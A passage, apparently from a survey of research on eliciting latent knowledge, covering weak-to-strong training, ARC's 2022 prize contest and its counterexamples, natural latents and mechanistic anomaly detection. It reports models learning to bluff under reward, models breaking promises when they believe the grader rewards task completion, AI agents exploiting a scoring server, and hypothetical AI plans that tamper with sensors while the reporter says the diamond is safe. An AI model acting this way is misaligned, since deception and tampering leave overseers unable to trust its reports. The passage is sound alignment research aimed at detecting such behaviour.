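Training on the same number of correct labels gave 40.0%. Without filtering, the chain gained only one point over a single step, so most of its success depends on knowing which answers to trust. The filtered labels beat the correct ones largely because of which puzzles the filter chose. Replacing the teacher's moves in the one-step experiment with the official solutions to the same puzzles lowered the score only from 44.1% to 43.6%.

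The trust function learns from correct labels on similar material. It transferred well between datasets with the same format, such as from one multiple-choice exam to another, but less well when the format changed. In ELK, people would have to supply the labels. If their mistakes followed a pattern, the trust function could learn to predict which answers people would approve.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for a better training method. A student with 4 billion parameters learned from a teacher with 0.5 billion to choose the better of two chatbot replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after five days, at a cost of about $18,000. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, used contrast-consistent search to help decide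 which of the teacher's labels to weight more heavily.

However, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the correct answers. They never saw those answers, but they could tell from the scores which methods were working. A developer with a superhuman predictor would have no such server. The agents also found shortcuts that bypassed the student's knowledge, such as the fact that the most common answer to a maths problem is often correct. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they had not elicited the model's own preferences well enough for the method to use.

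### Whether honesty survives further training

Researchers can also test whether an honest model will stay honest by continuing to train a single model under a reward that gives it an incentive to be dishonest. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) did this with small language models in *Honesty Is a Race*. In their main task, a model with 3 billion parameters receives some facts and rules and has to say whether a conclusion follows. A "yes" without a proof always earns *b*. A "no" earns *r* if the model also gives a valid list of everything that does follow, and nothing otherwise.

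When the true answer is "no", an unproved "yes" is a bluff that is certain to pay. If the model produces a valid list with probability *p*, honesty pays better on average only when

$$\frac{pr}{b}>1 .$$

On the easier version of the task, the model was 99% honest before this training began. Its honesty fell to 20% or less in every run with a ratio of 0.80, where bluffing was rewarded clearly more than honesty.

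Training longer under a reward that favours honesty helped. On the harder version, three runs that began at a ratio of 0.92 ended 20–47% honest. Three others started from a model already trained with a reward only for valid proofs and lists. With the same *r* and *b*, these runs never fell below 67% honest and ended at 78–82%. But the earlier training had also raised *p* from 0.66 to 0.77, which brought the ratio to 1.07, so honesty still earned more reward. The result therefore gives little support to the idea that a model stays honest because changing would take too large an update.

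Further training can also make a model's honesty depend more on what it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares an early and a late stage of a model's reinforcement learning. The researchers led some copies of each version to believe that the grader rewarded honesty, and others to believe that it rewarded finishing the task. The early version behaved much the same either way. The late version broke an explicit promise 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and far more often when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify figures in a report, showed the same pattern. A developer who saw only the copies that believed honesty was rewarded could easily conclude that the late version was reliable.

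The model's internal representation of the truth seems to persist through training better than its honesty does. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a linear probe on the easier task before the reinforcement learning and then left it unchanged. In ten models that had learned to bluff, the probe still separated conclusions that followed from those that didn't, with an AUROC of 0.92–0.99. But its scores had shifted, so the original cutoff wrongly accepted 55–98% of the conclusions that didn't follow. Moving the cutoff, which is about as small as an honest update could be, would correct many of these errors, but developers would need some correct labels to know where to move it.

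*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found similar stability under ordinary fine-tuning. Probes for truth trained on a base model were almost as accurate on its fine-tuned versions as probes trained on those versions directly. Both results fit the first half of ARC's strategy, in which a small change to the reporter is enough to keep up with the model. But the models in these experiments kept representing the truth in much the same way, while ARC's counterexample begins when the predictor starts to represent the world differently. If the predictor switches from representing gliders to representing cells, for example, there is no reason to expect a probe trained on gliders to still work.

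## The 2022 prize contest

In January and February 2022, ARC held a contest in which anyone could play the builder. It offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that survived every counterexample ARC had listed so far, so the breaker would have to assume something new about the world to defeat it. Six families of strategy won prizes, including sequences of reporters. A strategy could win without solving the problem, and ARC published a counterexample to each of the six families along with the results.

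### The rules

ARC promised $5,000 for any proposal that cleared the bar. The top prize was for a proposal ARC had not considered, if it looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. ARC offered intermediate amounts for promising ideas it already knew, new counterexamples, and other work that clarified the problem. Ideas did not have to be new to ARC because, according to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a major purpose of the contest was to support people while they learned the problem well enough to contribute. The contest also helped ARC look for people to hire.

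Entrants could describe a broad idea and give their own counterexample to it. If they gave no counterexample, they had to describe the idea precisely enough for ARC to see how to implement it. When several people submitted similar ideas, ARC could post the idea with a counterexample, which later entries also had to handle.

In the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one reader suggested adding a term to the loss that rewards the AI for using concepts people share. Another replied that an existing counterexample covered this, because the best predictor might be one nobody can understand, in which case the extra term would make the AI uncompetitive. The idea might still work in practice if the drop in performance were small and developers agreed to accept it, but ARC wanted a strategy that didn't depend on their agreement.

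ARC also paid for four proposals that people had made before the contest: $5,000 to David Dalrymple, $3,000 to Ramana Kumar, $2,000 to John Maxwell and $1,000 to Yonadav Shavit. It added the relevant counterexamples to the list. One of the four wrote in a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that they had asked ARC to give a quarter of the award to Scott Viteri, whose earlier comment had roughly doubled the winner's chance of having the idea. The quarter is Viteri's Shapley value, which in game theory is the average of what a person adds over every order in which the participants could have joined. Viteri adds half the value when joining second and none when joining first, which averages to a quarter.

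### What a proposal had to withstand

A new strategy had to work in a world with all of the following features, unless the entrant argued that some of them were impossible or could not occur together.

| Feature of the world | Strategy it defeats |
|---|---|
| People with AI assistants run out of computing budget before they understand everything the predictor represents | Having AI assistants teach people |
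| The concepts of the AI and of people can differ so much that translation takes a very long description | Having people adopt the net that predicts best |
| The human net is simpler than the predictor's, by any margin | Penalising complexity |
| One human concept can depend on a fixed share of an enormous predictor, so translation can take any amount of computation | Penalising computation time |
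| The human simulator can easily infer enough to answer people's questions as well as the direct translator | Asking questions that are meant to make simulation slow |
| A model can sometimes predict what people will believe before it knows the truth | Penalising the use of late variables |
| The predictor's net is vast but has a description shorter than the human net | Penalising reporters that work with many predictors |
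| The predictor foresees some tampering that looks innocent to people | Relying on human labels |
| After tampering, there may be no action that reveals it | Running experiments afterwards |
| Hidden tampering may have no recognisable likeness to visible tampering | Rejecting plans that resemble visible tampering |

The human net can be simpler than the predictor's net and still be longer than a description of the predictor's net, as two of these features require, because a short description can specify a complex net. In the Game of Life, for example, a few short rules govern an enormous grid.

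ARC deliberately left one gap in the list. The feature about easy inference covers questions that a person questioning the reporter could think of, but ARC couldn't rule out that someone designing the training algorithm would find a trick for generating harder ones.

Bayes nets were only one test case, and ARC privately checked ideas against other cases, such as a predictor that deduces conclusions from premises generated by a neural network. It advised anyone proposing a regularizer to find at least one concrete world with every feature on the list and confirm that the regularizer favored the direct translator there. Entrants could ignore predictors that had learned to plan or optimise internally, unless their own training scheme would encourage this.

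### "You get what you train for"

ARC also gave entrants a general recipe for breaking proposals. If training minimises a loss *L*, the breaker imagines a reporter that chooses its answers in order to minimise *L*, and asks whether it can do at least as well as an honest one:

$$L(r_{\text{bad}})\le L(r_{\text{honest}}).$$

The builder can reply either that training would not realistically produce such a reporter, for instance because a regularizer penalizes it, or that the strategy works even if the reporter is deliberately trying to get a low loss.

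In many of the counterexamples, the builder chose to reward a measurable sign of honesty, and the breaker found a dishonest way to produce more of it. For example, a reward for varied answers favours a reporter that picks stories at random, and a reward for answers that help another AI favours one that sends coded messages.

For this reason ARC suspected that better data would not be enough. It wanted the loss to depend on how the reporter works as well as on what it answers, and it judged proposals that only penalised behaviour more strictly. ARC thought the most likely exception was a loss that takes a lot of computation to cheat, probably one that the AI helps to compute.

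### Results

The first round covered entries received before 14 January. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people and $70,000 in prizes. Sam Marks won $20,000. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Viteri, Jacob Hilton and an anonymous entrant called P won $10,000 each. Maria Shakhova won $5,000, and Hilton shared another $5,000 with Holly Mandel. Holden Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000, but he sat on ARC's board and could not accept a prize.

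By the final deadline in mid-February, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won more than $20,000, which suggests that no entry met ARC's standard for the top prize.

The Alignment Research Center listed the winners by family:

| Family | Winners |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that help another AI | Hoagy Cunningham; Gary Dunkerley; Gabor Fuisz; Curtis Huebner; Holden Karnofsky; Victoria Krakovna, Ramana Kumar and Vikrant Varma; Dmitrii Krasheninnikov; James Lucassen; John Maxwell; Edmund Mills; James Payor; Mary Phuong; Andreas Robinson; Stefan Schouten; Carl Shulman; Simon Skade |
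| Require continuity | Sam Marks |
| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter reads | Bryan Chen; Jacob Hilton; Holden Karnofsky; Thane Ruthenis; Maria Shakhova; Kevin Wang |
| Compress the latent state | Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer; P |
| Change an answer and rerun the predictor | Abram Demski |
| Train reporters on successively stronger predictors | Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas; Oam Patel; Derek Shiller |

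The list has 29 entries for 32 prizes and omits Viteri. ARC later told an entrant that it had been inconsistent about listing people more than once.

### How reliable the judging was

The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC. Several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. Before the contest, ARC had described the space of strategies as large and mostly unexplored. The convergence is only weak evidence that the space is smaller than that, because all the entrants had read the same report and were trying to overcome the same counterexamples.

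The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also warned against reading much into who won. Its standards had shifted slightly between the two halves of the contest, and many decisions were close. For example, some proposals that limit what a reporter may read fail for almost the same reason as the penalty on late variables, and ARC found it hard to say whether this counted as a new counterexample. Most of these entries contained other ingredients that decided the outcome. ARC expected that it had made many mistakes and did not plan to correct them.

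A prizewinner challenged one decision after the results came out. One of this person's other entries had received only an honourable mention. It proposed training a model to generate the predictor's latent state *z* from a question *Q* and its answer *A*, with a penalty on the model's complexity. Developers would then get answers to new questions by running the model backwards with Bayes' rule:

$$P(A\mid Q,z)\;\propto\;P(A\mid Q)\,P(z\mid Q,A).$$

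The entrant argued that an honest model could map the word "diamond" directly to the predictor's representation of a diamond, while a dishonest model would first have to work out all the scenes in which a person would say "diamond", including those with a screen in front of the camera. Hidden messages would not help either, because the model does best by matching the true distribution of *z*.

The ARC researcher who replied had at first confused the entry with another by the same person, but later agreed that the idea seemed more promising than the versions that hidden messages defeat. The researcher worried that a single yes–no answer gives very little information about *z*. It can save the model at most one bit in describing the whole latent state, which may not be worth the added complexity. The researcher also sketched a counterexample modelled on the one for late variables but said it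 was not yet a formal description, so at least one entry left the contest without a fully worked-out counterexample.

Entrants could ask for feedback while they worked. In *Abstraction, Agents, and ELK*, Viteri resubmitted a proposal with highlighted changes that Mark Xu had requested by email. ARC had warned that it might not have time to respond to everyone. One unsuccessful entrant received short comments on the description of the experience but none on the proposed approach.

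### ARC's forecasts

When Christiano and colleagues published the report in December 2021, Christiano gave a 25% chance of major progress within a year, meaning progress that would qualitatively change ARC's picture of the problem. He also gave a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible at all. The report's introduction has a more hopeful forecast, that by the end of 2022 ARC would have made significant progress towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. The two forecasts are compatible because the second requires less progress.

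ARC was optimistic partly because its view of the problem had changed. It had first thought the core difficulty was finding any loss at all that favors the direct translator. By the time of the report, several of its techniques seemed to handle the simplest version of that difficulty. ARC was no longer sure that the problem had one fundamental obstacle rather than many technical ones, and nobody had produced a counterexample that cleanly captured such an obstacle.

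The contest did not change this picture much. In comments on the results, ARC's researchers wrote that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out a "simple trick" but had not run into a core obstruction. They still had several approaches to try and thought they were on track for the forecast in the introduction. One of them thought a full worst-case solution was still plausible, with "maybe 1/3rd chance". That is lower than Christiano's 50%, but it isn't clear whether it refers to the chance that a solution exists or that ARC would find one. ARC did not expect to relax the problem until it found a fundamental reason why the original was impossible, or had worked for a long time without tangible progress.

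### What others made of it

Some entrants thought ARC should relax the problem at once. One, who posted as throwaway8238, reduced it to two bits. The first records whether a diamond is visible, and the second records whether it is fake. The AI can read both bits, but people can read only the first. The honest answer is yes if the diamond is visible and not fake, while an AI that imitates people answers yes whenever it is visible. Labels based on what people can see will never favour the honest answer. The entrant concluded that "The problem as stated is unsolvable" for an arbitrary AI, but may be solvable for one whose training method and hardware are known.

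This is right about labels, and ARC had reached much the same view. But the builder can also penalise how a reporter arrives at its answers, which the two-bit version does not allow. A reader pointed out that the two-bit version also has no simple cases from which an AI could generalise to complex ones.

*ELK shaving*, a sceptical post, calls the problem an "incredibly narrow slice in reasoning space" and suggests that the elaborate game is exciting because it lets people feel they are making progress. It also asks how trusting the reporter differs from trusting the AI not to deceive anyone. That question restates the problem, since ARC doesn't propose to trust a reporter until it has reason to think training produced an honest one. The complaint about progress is stronger, because an entrant could win a prize just by making ARC think of a new counterexample.

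The contest did well at getting people to work on the problem. ARC received about twice as many entries in two months as an earlier AI alignment prize, which received 99 over four rounds between 2017 and 2019. People new to the field could compete. Karnofsky had next to no formal technical education and spent an estimated 20–30 hours on the problem. One winner of a retroactive award had been on LessWrong, the forum where much of the discussion took place, for about a month, and wrote that the money was an incentive to try harder.

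In a later review of the report, a participant recalled weekend retreats devoted to ELK and guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with it, quite plausibly more than 500. The reviewer benefited most from seeing the builder–breaker method in use, but found the report long and dense, and thought it explained too little about how ELK fits into a wider plan for making AI safe. The reviewer also thought it more natural to rank strategies by how much they reduce the chance of disaster than to discard each one at its first counterexample, and had some sympathy with the criticism that so much attention to one problem may have left researchers thinking less independently.

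## When the honest answer is unclear

The counterexamples so far assume that if training produced the direct translator, it would give the right answer. But sometimes people's concepts don't determine what the right answer is. In other cases, the direct translator reports what the predictor represents, but the owner still loses the diamond.

### Asking how things came about

Christiano and colleagues set borderline questions aside when looking for counterexamples, but they describe how they would like a reporter to handle a few. They ask why things look as they do. If a person on camera looks healthy, people assume that the person is healthy and the camera works. An actor or an edited video looks the same only because somebody deliberately made it look that way. In such cases, the reporter has to rule out the ordinary explanation, even if it can't describe the deception in human terms.

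Suppose the AI models the world as constantly changing fields, with no lasting objects. If nobody touches a chair between 7:05 and 7:06, the reporter should still answer that it is the same chair, because that is how people explain why it looks the same. If someone swaps every part for a matching one during that minute, whether it is the same chair is debatable, but the answer "it looks the same because nothing happened to it" would still be plainly false.

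Suppose people ask an AI to make a strawberry from scratch. It may be unclear whether the result counts as a strawberry, but people can ask where it came from. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier plant, and so on back to a time before the AI did anything unusual. If the AI assembled the fruit by unfamiliar means, the reporter may answer that the atoms came together by chance, or that something happened beyond human understanding. Either answer rules out the ordinary history, which is all ARC asks of the reporter.

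The human concept may itself be mistaken. Suppose people think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and ten guests fall ill after a party. ARC would like the reporter to answer that miasma was present, unless someone used the guest list to poison them one by one, in which case it should answer that there was none. ARC wouldn't accept such a case as a counterexample, because the theory of miasma is too vague for an answer to be unambiguously wrong.

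The answer "it happened by chance" could hide causes that people don't know about. If Bob picks the number 7 because tiny machines influenced a neuron, ARC accepts "chance" as the explanation, since people have no better account of such choices. Christiano had earlier worried that machines like these could steer people's decisions unnoticed. He came to think, without much confidence, that this problem is manageable because the machines matter only through effects people understand. If the machines bias people towards making paperclips, someone can ask whether people's choices lean that way without knowing that the machines exist, though they have to think of asking.

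### A faithful answer about the wrong diamond

The alignment researchers Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles helped develop an argument that even a perfect translator might not be enough. Suppose a plan permanently feeds every sensor the data it would have received if the vault had done nothing. The real diamond then no longer affects the footage, so an efficient predictor could stop tracking it and reuse the same variable for the diamond on the screen, which behaves exactly as the real one would in an undisturbed vault. The direct translator reads that variable and answers that the diamond is safe, even if a thief has taken the real one.

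The owner can also ask whether anyone has tampered with the sensors. The predictor has to represent tampering, because it can stop modeling the real diamond without losing accuracy only if the footage will never depend on the diamond again. But the plan might build a second AI that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor might then predict that the second AI will keep the footage normal without predicting how, just as a novice can predict losing to a chess champion without predicting the moves. In that case, it may represent neither the theft nor the tampering, and the owner would have to ask whether the plan builds an AI that could tamper with the sensors. Each example has some question that exposes it, but the researchers worry that there may be many more examples.

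One reply is that ELK guarantees only that the model won't give an answer it knows to be worse than another. If the AI doesn't know about the theft, it can't use that knowledge against people. But the part of the AI that chooses plans may know things the predictor doesn't, just as a plagiarist knows which passages are copied and a reader may not. The researcher who gave this reply therefore prefers a single network in which planning, prediction and reporting share most of their layers.

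That helps only if the planner represents what its plan will do. The SmartVault's AI could instead try many action sequences and keep the one with the best rating. That plan might lose the diamond without the AI representing the loss anywhere.

### What counts as knowing

Whether these examples are failures of ELK depends on what it means for a model to know something. Christiano has called the lack of a definition the main way ELK is not well-defined. His working idea is that a model knows a fact if it behaves differently depending on that fact in order to get a lower loss. *ELK Thought Dump* connects the difficulty to the old philosophical question of how beliefs correspond to reality. A predictor's activations don't come with anything like the scale and key that relate a map to its territory.

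Abram Demski considers three definitions of what the predictor knows. Under the broadest, it knows whatever anyone could infer from its activity. If it represents how a row of dominoes is set up, it counts as knowing how they will fall. A reporter that met this standard would be safe, but it would have to work out far more than the predictor did.

A narrower definition counts only knowledge that is easy to get at. Someone who owns a book about a sorting algorithm can use the algorithm, while someone with an encrypted copy can't. Demski proposes that the predictor knows the answer to a question in a given scene if a short, fast program could read it off the record of the predictor's computation. The program first outputs whether it can answer in this scene, and it has to be right whenever it does answer. Its length *K* and running time *T* must satisfy

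$$K+\log T<L .$$

Choosing *L* is hard. In the Game of Life example with patterns 1,000 cells wide, the translator took 5 million bits, so *L* has to be larger than that for the predictor to count as knowing where the objects are. But if a million-bit program could recognise one particular scene and print a stored answer, the predictor would count as knowing every fact about that scene, including facts it never represented. Demski accepts some overcounting, because a reporter that knows too much is still safe. The definition can also miss knowledge, since a program that is right 95% of the time doesn't count. Demski conjectures that an AI that can make plans that rely on a fact must know it in this sense for a fairly small *L*. If so, a reporter that found all such knowledge would reveal whatever the AI could use against people, though finding the programs might be intractable.

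The narrowest definition requires the predictor to know that it knows. Demski imagines someone who believes that water is made of tiny demons but whose predictions all agree with chemistry. A slightly different version of this person would give the chemist's answers, but the person doesn't realise this and so isn't deceiving anyone. Restricting ELK to knowledge that the AI knows it has might make the translator easier to find, but Demski had not formalised this definition.

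### Extending concepts beyond the training data

Even if the predictor clearly knows what happened, people's concepts may not cover it. Flint and co-authors argue in *Implications of automated ontology identification* that an automatic translation method would have to settle such cases too. They consider yes–no questions and a set of easy cases that people can label perfectly. The method must produce a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no" and answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

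Developers could add the new cases to the training data, train another predictor, perhaps on different sensors, and repeat. If they can always find a suitable predictor, the process would stop only when the reporter is right about everything.

Some of the later cases would lead people to revise their concepts, and how they revise them depends on what they want. The organisers of a paragliding event distinguished licensed from unlicensed pilots until a very experienced foreign pilot arrived without the required licence. They had to decide how to classify the pilot, and the facts allowed more than one answer. Or suppose surgery turns a dog into its mirror image. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog will starve because its body can't use any food on Earth. Mirroring a diamond, however, does no harm. To extend "healthy" sensibly to the dog and "safe" to the diamond, a reporter seems to need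 information about what people value, although its training labels contained only plain facts. *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* similarly argues that learning people's current concepts isn't enough to predict how they would change them.

Flint and co-authors have no formal proof of impossibility, and readers found several gaps in their argument. A reporter could keep improving forever without reaching the hard cases. For example, a reporter that judges whether essays are about astrology could handle essays with one more blank space at the end in each round, and never judge a genuinely new essay. Flint and co-authors agreed that they might need a stronger requirement, such as solving a fixed share of the remaining cases. Small errors also add up. If each round has an independent 99% chance of adding only correct labels, the chance that 100 rounds all do so is about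 37%.

Another reader objected that repetition can't produce information the labels didn't contain. Flint and co-authors replied that the labels might already contain enough information, and the rounds would then only work out what follows from it. They doubted this because it would mean that plain facts reveal human values.

The most effective reply is to let the reporter answer "ambiguous". The AI could then look for plans whose outcome is clear, and ARC's restriction to unambiguous questions already allows this. Flint and co-authors respond that knowing where a concept stops applying also depends on values. A reporter should ignore the surgeon moving or turning the dog, but not mirroring it. This is a real difficulty for a concept like health, but much less so for the location of a diamond, where a reporter can refuse to answer in many odd cases and still be useful.

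### Learners and planners inside the predictor

The translator also has to find the knowledge, which may not be in the predictor's main model. A predictor that has identified the objects in a room might train a small model of its own to simulate how they interact. That inner model has latent knowledge too, so the reporter has to solve a smaller ELK problem for each scene. It could train an inner reporter by a method that favours honesty, or it could train one to answer as a person would. Both approaches fit the labels, so the human simulator problem recurs for the inner model.

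A predictor might also plan its own calculations, using an inner model to choose what to write on a scratchpad. If it runs a learning algorithm on the scratchpad, there is latent knowledge both in the inner model and in whatever the algorithm learns.

ARC sketches some possible responses. Imitative generalization might show people the inner model so that they could apply ELK to it themselves. Developers might require evidence with each answer, for instance that it comes from the fastest function that answers a broad range of questions well. A method that makes the outer reporter honest might also make the inner one honest. ARC doubts this would work when the predictor plans, because a capable planner probably knows whether a scene could have appeared in training and may answer differently when it couldn't have. ARC had very little idea how hard these cases would be. They might be straightforward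 once the simpler problem is solved, or they might contain most of the difficulty.

### Whether AI systems share human concepts

All these problems would be easier if AI systems used roughly the same concepts as people. Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that they will, because the structure of the world leads very different minds to the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a limited version. Two agents assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, but may explain them with different hidden variables. A variable Λ is a *natural latent* if

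$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)\quad\text{and}\quad \Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2).$$

In other words, Λ explains everything the two observations have in common, and you can work Λ out from either one alone. The temperature of a gas is roughly such a variable. Two distant parts of the gas are unrelated once the temperature is known, and measuring either part is enough to find the temperature.

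If one agent uses a natural latent, the other agent's hidden variable determines it, as long as that variable also explains everything the observations have in common. This is because a natural latent can be read from either observation, and anything that can be read from both must be part of what they have in common. No other kind of concept has this guarantee, because the second agent might use *X*<sub>1</sub> or *X*<sub>2</sub> itself as its hidden variable, so a concept that always translates must be recoverable from either. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result.

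Not every pair of observations has a natural latent, and a natural latent in the SmartVault may not include the diamond's location. If a thief tapes a photograph over the lens, two stretches of footage recorded afterward can both reveal what the picture shows while neither reveals where the diamond is. The theorem's guarantee then covers the picture but not the diamond's location. The theorem also requires the agents to agree in their predictions, which people and the predictor did not do in the earlier example of strange correlations. Finally, the theorem establishes that a translation exists, but it doesn't limit the translation's length or provide a way to find it.

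Wentworth and Lorell think that minds mostly converge on the same concepts in practice. Babies learn words from a few examples, so they must already have singled out most of the things that words might refer to. Researchers also find recognisable concepts in neural networks.

A related proposal from 2024, the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, is that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared representation of reality. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) lists three suggested reasons: training favours simple solutions, larger networks have more possible solutions in common, and few representations work for many tasks at once.

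Researchers disagree about how far networks converge. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common measures of similarity rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. Wider networks match better by chance, and deeper ones have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. They corrected for this by shuffling the items to measure how similar two networks would look by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the similarity in which items are close neighbours remained.

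*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that this comparison mixed up overall structure and exact distances. The study joined all the items in each network by the shortest possible set of links, and found that more capable models increasingly agreed on which items were linked, but much less on how long the links were. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the correction itself may have removed the overall trend, which leaves the question open. Agreement about neighbours would be of limited use to ELK anyway, because a diamond and a good photograph of one might be close neighbours in every network.

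Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models on 800 reasoning problems. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' similarity was 0.875 in the layers before a probe could tell whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after. Untrained networks were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so much of the similarity seems to come from the networks' design. Gröger and colleagues found this similarity measure to be inflated, though inflation alone would not obviously explain the sharp drop between layers. Usama and Chang also trained probes to predict whether one model's answers were correct and applied them to other models. The probes were right 66% of the time, barely better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome.

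Comparisons with people are mixed too. In *Pixels over Symbols* (2026), networks trained on natural sensory input behaved more like people than networks trained on abstract input, which is encouraging for a predictor trained on video. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) found that reasoning models group visual puzzles by the operation involved, such as moving an object, even when the puzzles are meant to test different concepts. The models did worse on "same or different", order and counting. So they form recognisable concepts, but not always the ones a person would use to sort the puzzles.

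If future predictors shared human concepts, the direct translator could be short. That would remove the counterexamples that need a long translation, such as the one to the complexity penalty and the one in which people adopt a Bayes net with no node for diamonds. But the human simulator would remain. The theorems of Friedl and colleagues already assume that the AI and its developers use the same variables. Christiano's two-head scheme also began without a mismatch, and predicting human answers was still simpler there than answering honestly. A predictor with human concepts could also discover facts about transistors that no person knows, and people would still label the resulting tampering as a safe diamond.

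## Narrower and easier versions of the problem

*Narrow elicitation* avoids borderline cases by asking only plain questions that people already understand. ARC argues that this may be enough. People can reject a dangerous plan without judging all its effects, as long as they know whether they would stay safe and in control and whether anyone would tamper with the instruments they rely on. They can leave harder judgments, such as whether a strange new technology is good for them, to their future selves, who will know more. By contrast, earlier researchers on ontology identification often wanted a translation that would still work for plans that push the world into unfamiliar states.

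The main weakness of narrow elicitation is subtle manipulation. Suppose an AI shifts its owner's opinions a little in each daily conversation. After a year, an honest reporter still answers that the owner is healthy and free and that the cameras work. But the owner's future self, who was supposed to settle the hard questions, now holds opinions that the AI chose. The owner could ask whether the AI is manipulating anyone, but whether such persuasion counts as manipulation is itself a borderline question. ARC's argument works only if people can do their thinking away from such influence or can notice its effects.

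### Reasons for consistency

Even narrow elicitation needs an honest reporter. Of the approaches in its 2021 report, ARC was most excited about one that examines why a reporter's answers are consistent. For example, people expect a dropped object to fall, and a good predictor must have some internal structure that corresponds to this expectation. The direct translator's answers are consistent because it exposes that structure, while the human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that fits both the footage and people's expectations.

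If developers could trace these reasons, they could tell the two reporters apart even when both gave equally consistent answers. They could also more easily catch a reporter that had found a clever way to pass the checks, because its consistency would come from its own reasoning about the checks and not from the predictor.

ARC thinks of a reason as a way to verify that the answers are consistent. The crudest way is to run the whole model on many inputs and check whether they are. A more informative reason might be that one neuron represents a diamond being in the room at minute 10, another represents it being there at minute 11, and a large weight connects the two neurons.

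Training could then favour reporters whose consistency has a simple reason, or one that lies in the predictor. ARC also considered a statistical test. Let *H* be the hypothesis that people and the predictor are reasoning about the same reality and that the reporter matches the corresponding parts correctly. A reason *π* makes *H* more likely than not, roughly, if

$$\frac{P(\pi\mid H)}{P(\pi\mid\text{random reporter})}>\frac{1}{P(H)} .$$

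If *H* holds for only one reporter in a million, developers would have to find a reason that is over a million times more likely under *H*. The human simulator should fail this test because its internal search already explains its consistency. ARC acknowledged that it could not yet define a reason precisely, so it could not turn the approach into an algorithm.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

ARC spent most of the following year on this approach, and found a version that needs no reporter. Christiano describes it in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022):

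1. Developers collect scenes in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does.
2. They look for an explanation *π* of why the predictor so often forecasts an undisturbed diamond in these scenes. The explanation has to come from the predictor's weights and the kind of input it receives.
3. When the predictor forecasts an undisturbed diamond in a new scene, they test whether *π* accounts for it.
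4. If it doesn't, they treat the scene as possible tampering.

This is easier than ELK in one important respect, because it doesn't require finding out how the predictor represents a diamond. Suppose the usual explanation for the picture is that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but the explanation fails because the arrangement of atoms wasn't stable. It fails even if the fake matches the original atom for atom. Diamonds normally persist because small disturbances don't rearrange their atoms, whereas the swap is a huge disturbance that happens to leave the arrangement unchanged.

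Nobody expects to prove that a vast simulation of physics keeps diamonds in place, so ARC wants something weaker than a proof, called a *heuristic explanation*. It derives an estimate by treating quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two. They have no proof that there are infinitely many, but there should be if primes are scattered more or less at random. For neural networks, a simple version is *covariance propagation*. It approximates the values in each layer by a normal distribution and calculates how the averages and correlations carry over to the next layer, without running the network on any particular input.

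Developers could instead just look for unusual activations. In a talk, *Heuristic Arguments*, ARC's Eric Neyman objects that the feature that makes a case anomalous may be a nonlinear function of the activations, such as the product of three of them. He hopes the explanation will identify which of these features matter, so that developers know where to look for outliers.

### Deciding which reasons are normal

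A real predictor may have many reasons for forecasting an undisturbed diamond, and the training scenes may include some tampering that nobody noticed. The developers don't know which reasons are bad, but they can choose a small number *ε* that they are confident exceeds the share of bad ones. Let *p*<sub>k</sub> be the share of safe-looking training scenes that reason *k* accounts for. ARC calls a set of reasons *S* "plausibly good" if

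$$\sum_{k\in S}p_k\ge 1-\varepsilon .$$

The developers flag a new scene if some plausibly good set fails to explain it.

Suppose *ε* is 0.1%, and that nobody attempts a theft in 90% of the safe-looking training scenes, the vault stops a thief in 9.99%, and tampering hides a theft in 0.01%. The first two reasons cover 99.99% of the scenes, so they form a plausibly good set that excludes tampering, and the developers flag any new scene that depends on tampering. A set without successful defences would cover only 90.01%, so every plausibly good set includes successful defences, and the developers don't flag a new defence of the same kind.

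However, if successful defences make up only 0.05% of the training scenes, a plausibly good set can leave them out too. The developers then flag a clever defence just as they would flag tampering. ARC considers this a severe problem, because people want a capable AI to protect the diamond in ways they haven't seen before.

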